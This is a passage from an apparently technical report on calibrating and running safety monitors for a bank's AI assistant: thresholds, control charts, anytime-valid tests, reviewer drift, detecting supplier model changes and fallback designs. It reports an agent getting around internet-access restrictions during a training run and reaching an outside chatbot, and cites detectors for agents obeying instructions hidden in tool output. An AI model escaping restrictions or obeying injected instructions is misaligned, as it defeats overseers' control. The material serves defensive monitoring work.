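Schirmer and colleagues also use their rules to limit missed detections, by choosing the most permissive threshold that still catches the required share of unsafe cases. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses at most 10 per cent of unsafe conversations requires a bank with at least 29 of them and a threshold that flags every one. Finding 29 by random sampling would mean labelling about 2,900 conversations. Unsafe conversations are easier to find among past alarms, but these leave out the failures that the monitor missed. In the mathematics tests, a strict limit on missed detections led to many false alarms. Whether any threshold can meet the targets for both missed detections and false alarms depends on the detector.

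### How a single threshold performed

In their mathematics experiments, Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on solutions by the language models Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90 per cent of the problems right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26 per cent. Both rules kept false alarms within their targets.

They compared this with the method in *E-valuator*, which looks at the whole history of scores. It estimates how much more common a history is among failures than among successes:

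M_t = p(s₁, …, s_t | unsafe) / p(s₁, …, s_t | safe).

For example, scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 are all below the bank's threshold of 0.70. If such a run is eight times as common in unsafe conversations as in safe ones, M is 8. If the ratios were exact, raising an alarm when M reaches 20 would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent, however long the conversation. (Similar tests can follow a rate across many conversations.) In practice the ratios are estimates, and on Mistral's solutions this version of the test exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5 and 10 per cent. A second version, which sets the limit on M from calibration cases, stayed within its targets and caught about as many wrong solutions as the high-probability single threshold.

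The quickest alarms, about halfway through a wrong solution, came from the single threshold. The more complex method raised its alarms later.

The results on harmful content depended mostly on the detector. One dataset contained conversations in which people had tried to get a language model to behave harmfully. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored these conversations, and detection stayed below 80 per cent even with generous false-alarm targets. On another dataset, a small model trained specifically to spot harm word by word brought detection close to 100 per cent. All the monitors kept false alarms under control on both datasets.

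Using a signal that takes less compute can also reduce detection, even when the threshold is carefully calibrated. Detection fell from over 90 per cent to about half when Schirmer and colleagues used Mistral's own word probabilities instead of a separate scoring model. The false-alarm targets in this comparison ran from 5 to 50 per cent, much looser than most banks would accept, so it gives little evidence of how either signal would perform at 1 per cent.

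Sadhuka and colleagues report less favourable results for a single threshold. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed false alarms on up to 40 per cent of correct answers. Their own method caught 78 per cent of failures, with false alarms on 31 per cent of correct answers. A single threshold set with the binomial rule caught only 36 per cent of failures, with false alarms on 12 per cent of correct answers, leaving most of the allowance unused.

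Coarse scores may explain part of this. In that test, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote its estimate of success as text, and language models tend to give round numbers. Suppose that among the bank's 500 safe conversations, 6 have a highest score of 0.9 and 40 have a highest score of 0.8. The binomial rule allows 16 alarms, but flagging scores above 0.8 produces 6 and flagging scores of 0.8 or above produces 46. The bank has to use the higher threshold and accept weaker detection. It could get finer scores by averaging several answers from the reviewer model.

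Converting scores into accurate probabilities doesn't replace either rule. Sadhuka and colleagues also tried this and still exceeded their false-alarm targets. If the probabilities are accurate, 70 per cent of the conversations that score 0.7 are unsafe, but the bank can't work out from this what share of its safe conversations will score that high.

The bank should start with a single threshold, which needs only one number and a modest calibration set. If the scores build up slowly over a conversation, it should try the more complex method.

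### Good ranking, poor alarms

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC that Duan used, and it equals the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. Unlike AUROC, precision depends on the base rate, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes.

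A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold the bank needs. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 safe conversations score higher than every unsafe one, and the other 940 score lower than every unsafe one. A random unsafe conversation then scores higher than a random safe one 94 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe conversation also flags at least 6 per cent of the safe ones, so if the bank can flag at most 5 per cent of safe conversations, the monitor catches no unsafe ones.

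Gao found something similar in a test where detectors predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times, and alarms were counted per case rather than per attempt. A case had a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. The test had 75 cases with safe attempts and 38 with unsafe ones, including 31 with both.

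The probe that averaged the model's activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and four at the 10 per cent threshold. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, so both were stricter than the test cases required. With 100 safe calibration cases, the 5 per cent threshold is the second-highest safe score, so two safe cases with unusually high scores can set it too high for unsafe cases to reach.

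The main monitors failed differently. At the setting meant to flag 10 per cent of safe cases, the main probe flagged 18.7 per cent, and the text detector and a combination of the two each flagged 20 per cent. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of a result at least as bad as the probe's would have been about 0.2 per cent, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The two sets used different user tasks, and the safe cases in the test set evidently scored higher than those in the calibration set.

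Gao labels the test insufficient because it had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had set in advance as the minimum. Even so, a detector that catches none of 38 cases is unlikely to have a true detection rate above about 8 per cent. The AUROC of 0.92 isn't quite comparable with the detection rate, because it counts single attempts while the detection rate counts cases. The results also depended heavily on the alarm unit. When Gao counted only one of the ten attempts per case, the text detector's detection rate at the 10 per cent setting varied from 5 to 94 per cent, depending on which attempt was counted.

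Gao's other tests had mixed results. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught 64 per cent of them at the 5 per cent setting and 74 per cent at the 10 per cent setting, below Gao's requirement of 80 per cent. The probe was still useful, because adding activations to the text detector raised detection at the 5 per cent setting by 26 percentage points. A test with a web-browsing agent had only 23 safe calibration cases, too few even for a 10 per cent target, so the monitor abstained. Gao does not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

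In one exploratory test, Gao trained a detector to predict refusals, focusing the training on ranking cases well where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent setting detection rose from 78 to 81 per cent and false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent. A similar attempt at the 5 per cent setting cut detection from 72 to 57 per cent. Gao had already seen the test results, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new data.

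AUROC also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. De Negri and colleagues' study of repetition loops included a rule that raised an alarm only when a response reached its maximum length. All looping responses reach that length and hardly any others do, so the rule's AUROC was about 0.999 on all three models. But the rule can never give advance warning, because by then the model has already filled the available space with repetition. Several probes had almost the same AUROC, but on two of the models they typically raised the first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. On the third model, they usually raised it after the loop had started.

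The bank should therefore compare detectors by their detection rate at the false-alarm rate it can handle, and by how early their alarms come.

### When the guarantees stop holding

Both calibration rules assume that live conversations come from the same population as the calibration set. This assumption is called exchangeability. If someone shuffled the calibration and live cases together, no one could tell statistically which was which. Gao adds that the high-probability rule also requires the cases to be independent. Fifty conversations with one customer therefore provide far less evidence than fifty with different customers.

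Calibration can carry over well when these conditions roughly hold. De Negri and colleagues set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per response and measured 4.5 to 5.6 per cent on new prompts from the same sources. The rate was below 1 per cent on prompts from sources kept out of training and calibration. But on two of the models, the probes that read the unmodified activations gave fewer early warnings on those prompts. The share of their alarms that came before the loop fell from 59 to 20 per cent on one and from 26 to 12 per cent on the other. The bank can therefore stay within its false-alarm limit while its monitor becomes less useful.

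Ordinary changes at the bank can break the assumption. A new savings account brings questions that the calibration set doesn't contain, and a new version of the assistant changes the wording that the detector scores. If conversations lengthen from ten responses to twenty, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can rise to nearly 10 per cent with the same detector and threshold. People also break the assumption when they choose their messages to get past the monitor.

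The calibration set also needs to be a random sample of all the bank's conversations, including those that set off no alarm. Employees have already labelled thousands of conversations that did set off alarms, and many of these turned out to be safe, but they are the safe conversations with the highest scores. If the bank calibrated on them, it would set the threshold far too high and miss many failures.

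The guarantee applies only if the bank fixed the detector and the threshold rule before it looked at the calibration results. If engineers try twenty detectors on the same 500 conversations and keep the one that looks best, part of its apparent advantage is luck. They should choose the detector on other data and use the calibration set once, to set the threshold.

Finally, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent overall can be much higher for some customers. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, the text detector at its 5 per cent setting flagged 2.7 per cent of all safe cases but 14 per cent of those that involved the messaging program Slack. The 14 per cent is a rough figure because there were only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks. At the bank, the same could happen to customers who write in poor English. To guarantee them a rate of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the bank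 would need at least 59 safe conversations from that group.

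## Detecting gradual change across many outputs

A threshold on each conversation can work as planned while the assistant gets worse. Suppose the share of bad responses, such as wrong answers and forbidden refunds, rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the bank's traffic. That adds 1,000 bad responses a day, but 99.7 per cent of responses are still fine. A detector that catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones would raise 12,670 alarms a day instead of 11,780, an 8 per cent increase that employees could mistake for a busy day. To notice the rise, the bank has to count bad responses over time and compare the count with its baseline.

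### A control chart

Each day the bank draws 10,000 responses at random and has its reviewer model judge them, which costs $100. Assume for now that the reviewer's verdicts are correct. In a normal month 0.2 per cent of these responses are bad, or 20 a day, though the daily count varies by chance. A control chart plots the daily rate against a limit that chance alone will rarely cross. The usual limit is three standard deviations, or three sigma, above the baseline:

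limit = p₀ + 3 √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p₀ is the baseline rate and n is the number of responses reviewed. The standard deviation here is 0.0447 percentage points, so the limit is 0.334 per cent. That is 33.4 cases in 10,000, so the chart raises an alarm at 34. While the true rate stays at 0.2 per cent, this happens on about one day in 370.

If the true rate rises to 0.3 per cent, the average day has 30 bad responses, which is still under the limit. The count reaches the 34 needed for an alarm on only about one day in four, so the bank waits four days on average, and more than a week about one time in eight. Reviewing 40,000 responses a day would cost $400 and lower the limit to 0.267 per cent. The bank would then detect the rise on the first day about nine times in ten.

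The formula assumes that bad responses occur independently, but at a real bank they won't. A confusing new fee can produce a dozen wrong answers in one morning. If the daily count in healthy months has a standard deviation of 6 instead of 4.5, the count will reach 34 four or five times a year even when nothing is wrong. The bank should therefore measure the spread from its own records, and keep the baseline fixed until someone decides to change it. A baseline recalculated automatically each month from the previous month's results will rise along with a slow increase in bad responses and hide it. An attacker could also shift such a baseline on purpose.

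### A cumulative-sum chart

The control chart judges each day alone, so it ignores the fact that 28, 29 and 33 bad responses on successive days are more suspicious together than separately. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 25).

Here x_t is the number of bad responses on day t, and 25 is halfway between the normal 20 and the 30 that the bank wants to detect. The total can't fall below zero, so a month of low counts can't offset a later rise. The bank raises an alarm when the total exceeds 10. In this invented week, the true rate rises to 0.3 per cent on Thursday.

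| Day | Bad responses | Difference from 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 22 | −3 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 17 | −8 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 26 | +1 | 1 |
| Thursday | 28 | +3 | 4 |
| Friday | 29 | +4 | 8 |
| Saturday | 33 | +8 | 16 (alarm) |

The control chart would have raised no alarm all week. On average, the CUSUM detects this rise in about three days, compared with four for the control chart, and raises a false alarm roughly every 480 days. The advantage is greater for smaller rises. If the true rate rose to only 0.25 per cent, the control chart would take about 20 days and the same CUSUM about 11.

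### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Many statistical tests allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. A team that runs such a test on fresh data every morning has a better than even chance of a false alarm within two weeks. The bank could decide in advance to look only once, at the end of the quarter, but then a fault might go undetected for three months.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in the monitoring of reviewer models. It used what Li describes as the usual industry practice, which is to compare the most recent scores with the normal level each time a new score arrives, using a test at the 5 per cent significance level. This raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

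An anytime-valid test's guarantee about false alarms holds however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. Most of these tests use an e-process, which *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains as the wealth of someone betting against the claim that all is well. The bettor starts with 1 and stakes their entire wealth on each new observation. The bets must be fair, meaning that if the claim is true, the bettor's wealth isn't expected to grow.

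At the bank, the claim is that at most 0.2 per cent of responses are bad. Let the bettor start with $1 and multiply it by 1.5 for each bad response and by 0.997/0.998, just under 1, for each good one. At a rate of 0.2 per cent the expected multiplier is

0.002 × 1.5 + 0.998 × (0.997/0.998) = 1,

so the bet is fair. A day with 20 bad responses among the 10,000 shrinks a dollar to 15 cents, while a day with 30 turns it into $8.75. The bank raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that it will accept. For 5 per cent, that is $20. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, state the theorem behind this rule, Ville's inequality:

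P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α | the claim is true) ≤ α.

The word "ever" is what allows the bank to look after every response for as long as it likes.

A bettor who starts on the Thursday in the table has $3.88 that night and more than $22 on Friday, a day before the CUSUM's alarm. But one who starts on Monday has less than three cents left by Wednesday night, and recovers to only about $17 by Saturday. After a healthy month, a bettor would have almost nothing left to bet. The bank can avoid this by dividing the opening dollar among 365 bettors who start on successive days, and adding up their wealth. The chance of any false alarm during the year is still at most 5 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the CUSUM. An alarm now takes a little over four days on average, about a day longer than with the CUSUM. That extra day seems worth accepting where a false alarm takes the assistant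 out of service.

These payouts suit a rise to 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were 0.25 per cent, the wealth would grow so slowly that the alarm might take around two months. Much recent research is therefore about choosing better bets. Kurečka and colleagues point out that the limit on false alarms depends only on the bets being fair, so a designer can choose everything else to make the alarm faster. Their monitor averages over many betting strategies. Cao and colleagues adjust the size of each bet based on the observations so far.

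So far, researchers have mostly tried these methods on systems unlike the bank's. Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 monitoring tasks in 23 environments where an agent moves between states, and their monitor detected mismatches faster than earlier monitors did. Cao and colleagues tested their method on standard test systems with random disturbances and on a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. On the robot model, monitoring together with a fixed intervention reduced unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. The history-based test in *E-valuator* is also an e-process, but its odds are estimated. The bank's odds come directly from the claim it is testing, so they don't need to be estimated, but the guarantee still depends on correct verdicts.

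### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The reviewer will in fact make mistakes, and so will the cheaper detector that scores all million responses. The share of responses that a detector flags includes both real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = π × d + (1 − π) × f,

where π is the true rate of unsafe responses, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Solving for π gives

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f).

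If a monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and it flags 1.089 per cent of responses, the true violation rate is (1.089 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.1 per cent.

When failures are this rare, the estimate depends heavily on the exact false-alarm rate. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses is still 0.1 per cent but the detector's false-alarm rate is 1.05 per cent. The detector will then flag 1.139 per cent of responses. If the bank still assumes a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it will estimate the unsafe rate as (1.139 − 1) / 89, or 0.16 per cent, which is more than 50 per cent too high. If the false-alarm rate were actually 0.9 per cent, the same calculation would give a negative rate of unsafe responses.

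Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent to within 0.05 percentage points takes roughly 150,000 labelled safe responses. The bank would do better to estimate the base rate from the alarms that employees review, because that method doesn't use the false-alarm rate. The formula is more useful for tracking change, because if d and f stay constant, an error in f shifts every day's estimate by nearly the same amount, and a rise in the base rate is still visible.

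The reviewer's errors may not stay constant, though. The reviewer is also a model, and its supplier may update it or the bank's staff may rewrite its instructions. According to Li, research on imperfect model reviewers has mostly treated their errors as fixed. If the reviewer suddenly becomes stricter, the bank's chart shows a jump in bad responses even though the assistant hasn't changed, and engineers may undo a good update.

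Li's solution uses anchors, which are examples people labelled before monitoring began. The current reviewer rescores them at regular intervals. A change in the assistant can't affect these examples, so if the gap between the reviewer's scores and the human labels changes, the reviewer has changed. One e-process monitors that gap and another monitors the product. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the system attributes the change to the reviewer.

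Li tested this on two datasets, one of them for summarisation, with two real changes of reviewer. Replacing one Gemini model with another moved the scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected this change in all 60 runs in the main set-up, and the system never attributed it to the product. A Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, kept false alarms within bounds but detected the change in only 8 per cent of runs. The other change, a stricter scoring prompt, did set off the product alarm, but the system correctly attributed the change to the reviewer in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on the other.

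The anchor check has to run often enough to detect a change in the reviewer before the product alarm goes off, or the system will attribute the change to the product. The anchors also have to resemble current traffic. If a reviewer has become worse only at judging mortgage questions, its scores on a set of old questions about fees will stay the same, and the check will miss the problem.

### A rise in one part of the traffic

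The bank needs separate charts for separate products, for the same reason it needs separate ceilings. If questions about one savings account make up 1 per cent of responses and their error rate jumps from 0.2 to 10 per cent, the overall rate rises only to about 0.3 per cent. A chart for that account, covering about 100 reviewed responses a day, would show bad responses rising from one every five days to ten a day.

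Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make the same argument about safety-critical systems. A camera-based system fails more often in heavy rain than in clear weather, which a single failure rate can hide. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each, along with its uncertainty. For a program that detects people and vehicles in road images, the separate estimates revealed weaknesses in particular situations and gaps in the data that the overall rate had hidden.

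Li studied a case where quality fell mildly in only one topic and the cheap reviewer couldn't detect it. A monitor that pooled all topics missed the fall completely, even when an expensive reviewer also checked 30 per cent of the items. A monitor that followed each topic separately found it with the same amount of checking.

Each additional chart adds another chance of a false alarm. To compensate, Li raises the wealth needed for an alarm in proportion to the number of charts, so with 50 products the bank's threshold would rise from $20 to $1,000. Evidence also builds up slowly for small groups. The bank should also keep the overall chart, since it will detect a small rise across all products sooner than any product's own chart.

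### When nobody knows the right answer

All these charts need someone or something to decide which responses were bad. In many systems, the correct answers become known late or never. Naveed and colleagues write in their 2025 review that teams then use drift as a stand-in for performance, and the review distinguishes several kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when more customers ask about mortgages. Label drift is a change in the model's predictions. Something similar happens when an assistant grants 19 per cent of refund requests instead of 12. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. If the bank rewrites its refund policy, for example, the same request may need a different answer.

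The bank can measure data drift and label drift without any labels, but neither is a measure of harm. A television programme about overdrafts might double the number of questions about them, which would raise an alarm on a drift chart even if the assistant answered every one correctly. If the fee list goes out of date, the assistant's answers become wrong, but a drift chart would not show this because neither the questions nor the answers have changed.

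This problem persists even with better statistics. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which studies language models that look up documents before answering, notes that one family of anytime-valid tests checks whether the distribution of scores has changed. These tests can therefore raise an alarm even when the system misses no more answers than before. The paper instead tests whether the miss rate stays within its allowed limit, including after the operator changes the model.

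Lenders face a version of this problem with models that predict which borrowers will default. Defaults rise in a recession, but the model may still identify the riskiest borrowers as well as before. A change in the mix of borrowers can also affect the usual measures of how well the model ranks them. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) therefore takes each month's total number of defaults as given and tests whether the model's scores still separate the loans that default from those that don't as well as they should. A general rise in defaults doesn't set off this monitor. The lender has to track the total separately, because a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate the risk of every one.

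In medicine, AI is harder to monitor when there are no labels to check its outputs against. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study that used simulation, describes the monitoring of AI in radiology as mostly manual and reactive. Hospitals rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm, and many of their methods need a confirmed diagnosis for comparison. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that reports X-rays it judges normal without a radiologist looking at them. The usual audit compares radiologists' readings, so it doesn't work for these X-rays. Reports of harm are a poor substitute because hospitals file so few of them for medical devices.

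The article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. The number they need to read depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose the software clears 1,000 X-rays a week and misses disease in 1 per cent of them, and radiologists reread 50. They will find one error every two weeks on average. If the miss rate doubles, they will find one a week, and it could take months to tell this increase apart from chance. Random sampling is still the right approach, because it is the only one of these methods that can find errors nobody has suspected, but 50 X-rays a week is too few to detect such a change quickly.

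### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

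Another bug, from 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions. The third arose when a change in how Claude picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The fault sometimes made the model drop the most probable token. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024, and that workaround had been hiding the fault.

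An average over all requests would have shown little at first. If the wrong servers gave poor answers 15 per cent of the time instead of 5, then with 0.8 per cent of requests affected, the overall share of poor answers would have risen only from 5 to 5.08 per cent. A chart for each type of server would have shown the problem far more clearly. Users were more likely to notice, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

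Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company relied too heavily on noisy tests. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody connected them with that day's change. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

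Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
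- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to release riskier changes gradually.

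In both cases users noticed first, and Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their early complaints from the usual level of complaints. A bank could plot complaints per 10,000 conversations on a CUSUM chart and mark the date of every change to the system. Marking the dates takes little effort, and it might have helped Anthropic connect the complaints of 29 August to that day's change. Customers won't report errors they can't recognise, such as a plausible but wrong interest rate.

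### Detecting a supplier's changes from outside

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. To check such a statement, or to know when to repeat its own tests, a bank that rents a model needs a method that works through the supplier's interface. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether suppliers' public documents let outsiders tell when a model has changed. It warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using.

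*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets out the basic method as a statistical test with two stages. The customer records the model's responses to a set of requests at the start, then repeats the requests later and tests whether the responses differ by more than chance would produce. Such a difference could come from further training, quantisation or a new system prompt, among other things. Each check costs money, so the test is designed to use as few tokens as possible.

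Some interfaces return log probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each possible token. These carry much more information than the text. A model might output "yes" both before and after an update, while the probability of "yes" falls from 0.81 to 0.78. The values vary slightly between calls even when the model hasn't changed, so the customer can't just check whether they are equal. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses simple statistics to allow for this variation, and detects changes as small as one step of further training. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers' models, returned log probabilities.

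The task is harder with text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for suppliers that answer some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. Honest suppliers also differ from one another, such as in their default system prompts or in how much randomness they allow. These settings shift all the responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that are unusual for the advertised model at any randomness setting. *API-TAIL* uses this difference to detect substitution. The researchers tested the method on 143,955 responses from 26 honest endpoints and seven that served substitute models. The method requires estimating how surprising each response would be for the advertised model, which is easiest when anyone can download that model, as with the Qwen and Gemma models in the test.

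Any of these methods can miss a change that affects few requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to a faulty server, as with Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, a customer who sends 100 independent test requests has a 45 per cent chance of never reaching that server. A detected change may also be an improvement, so the bank should respond by rerunning its tests on refunds and product terms, and by checking that the detector's threshold still gives the false-alarm rate the bank chose.

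## Responding when a limit is crossed

When a detector flags a response, or a chart shows that bad responses are becoming more common, the bank has at least eight options, listed here roughly in order of force.

| Response | What the bank does | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the conversation for a later check | Almost nothing |
| Ask for human review | Holds the refund until an employee decides | Two minutes of an employee's time and a wait for the customer |
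| Regenerate | Discards the draft and has the assistant write another | A short delay |
| Refuse | Sends a standard reply | One customer gets no answer |
| Restrict tools | Turns off refunds but keeps the chat running | Every customer who is due a refund waits |
| Fall back | Replaces the assistant with a scripted menu | All customers get a worse service |
| Roll back | Restores last week's model and prompt | Customers lose the new version's improvements |
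| Stop | Closes the assistant | All customers have to phone |

Restricting tools, falling back, rolling back and stopping the service affect every customer, so they need stronger evidence than one alarm. At a threshold of 0.70 the monitor raises 10,890 alarms a day, so a rule that stopped the service at each alarm would keep it closed permanently. A sustained rise on a control chart is a better reason to act, as is a single confirmed severe failure, such as the assistant showing a customer somebody else's account.

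The bank can weigh costs here much as it did when it chose the threshold. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that the response would prevent, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. The response is worthwhile if

q × H > (1 − q) × C.

The assistant proposes 5,000 refunds a day, or about 208 an hour. Suppose that turning off the refund tool for an hour costs the bank $5 in goodwill per delayed customer, or $1,040 in total. If the alarm has an 8 per cent chance of being real, the bank should turn off the tool only if doing so would prevent more than about $12,000 of harm. If the chance is 80 per cent, the threshold falls to $260.

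Both sides of the formula depend on what can be undone. The bank can often reclaim a refund it paid by mistake, but it can't make a customer forget a stranger's bank balance, so it should act on weaker evidence to prevent a data leak than to prevent a mistaken refund. A response that is easy to undo, such as holding a payment, also does less harm when the alarm is false.

Regenerating a flagged draft gives the assistant another chance to produce an unsafe draft that the detector misses. Suppose half of the drafts that the bank's assistant writes for one customer's question are unsafe, and the detector catches 90 per cent of unsafe drafts and flags 1 per cent of safe ones. If the bank refuses after the first alarm, the customer has a 5 per cent chance of getting an unsafe answer. If it regenerates until a draft passes, the chance rises to 9 per cent. The bank should allow one more attempt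 and then refuse.

Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if a recent change caused the fault. If both versions use the same outdated fee list, the old one will quote the same wrong fees. The bank also has to keep the old prompt, tool settings and detectors. For example, a probe trained on the new model may misjudge the old one.

### Handing control to something simpler

Engineers in aviation and robotics design the fallback in advance, often using the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces this architecture to a 2001 publication by Sha and describes its later use in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts: a high-performance learned controller, a runtime monitor, a simpler verified controller, and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers.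 The learned controller normally runs the machine, and the verified one takes over when the machine nears the limits of its safe operating conditions.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. For example, a warehouse robot travelling at its top speed of 2 metres per second needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop if it can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. If the monitor checks the distance to the wall ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to hand over to the braking controller as soon as it finds the wall within 2.2 metres. An alarm raised when the wall was 1 metre away would be correct but too late to prevent a crash.

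This design should also let engineers replace the complex controller without repeating the whole safety argument, because the argument depends on the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the argument depend on the controller as well. At the bank, the code that enforces the $200 cap works the same way whichever model proposes the refund. The classifier for investment advice is less independent of the model, because the bank chose its threshold using one model's replies.

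A bank that rents its model can use the same pattern. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex, which uses runtime checks to keep a system safe when nobody can inspect the controller's internals.

The simple controller is harder to define for a language model. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting the approach to language-model agents as an open question, because these agents fail more through faulty reasoning and ignored procedures than through broken hardware. In *GURU*, learned agents do the complex work, a validated solver or algorithm provides the trusted alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. This works for engineering problems with a calculable answer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a similar gate in front of changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate reliably enforces the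 approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic.

The bank has several candidates:

- **A fixed reply** with a phone number is easy to verify, because an employee can read all of it.
- **A scripted menu** might offer 200 approved answers that customers reach by pressing buttons. It can't answer unusual questions, but employees can check every answer in advance.
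- **Read-only tools** let the assistant look up a fee but not refund it. This removes the risk to payments and leaves the risk of wrong answers.
- **Employees** can handle almost anything, but not at this volume. If conversations average ten responses, the assistant handles 100,000 a day. At ten minutes each, that is the daily work of about 2,000 people.
- **An older or smaller language model** would give customers the best service, but nobody has verified it either.

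An older model may also have the same faults as the new one. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where the main worry is faults shared by every identical copy of a program. Engineers there protect against these faults with backups of a different design. The scripted menu is probably the bank's best general fallback, with employees handling urgent cases.

Even a fixed reply can do harm if it leaves out an urgent option. A customer whose card has just been stolen needs to block it at once, so the menu must offer that. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that robots can be dangerous if they stop suddenly while balancing or carrying a load. A software agent can also do harm if it stops between taking money from one account and paying it into another, so the fallback has to complete or reverse the transfer before the agent stops.

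### Acting before the harm is done

A response prevents harm only if it comes in time:

detection delay + decision delay + time to act < time to harm.

OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 shows why the time to act needs its own term. During a training run, an agent got around restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's report, gives the times:

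| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent gets a reply from outside | |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alert of the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run | 149 |

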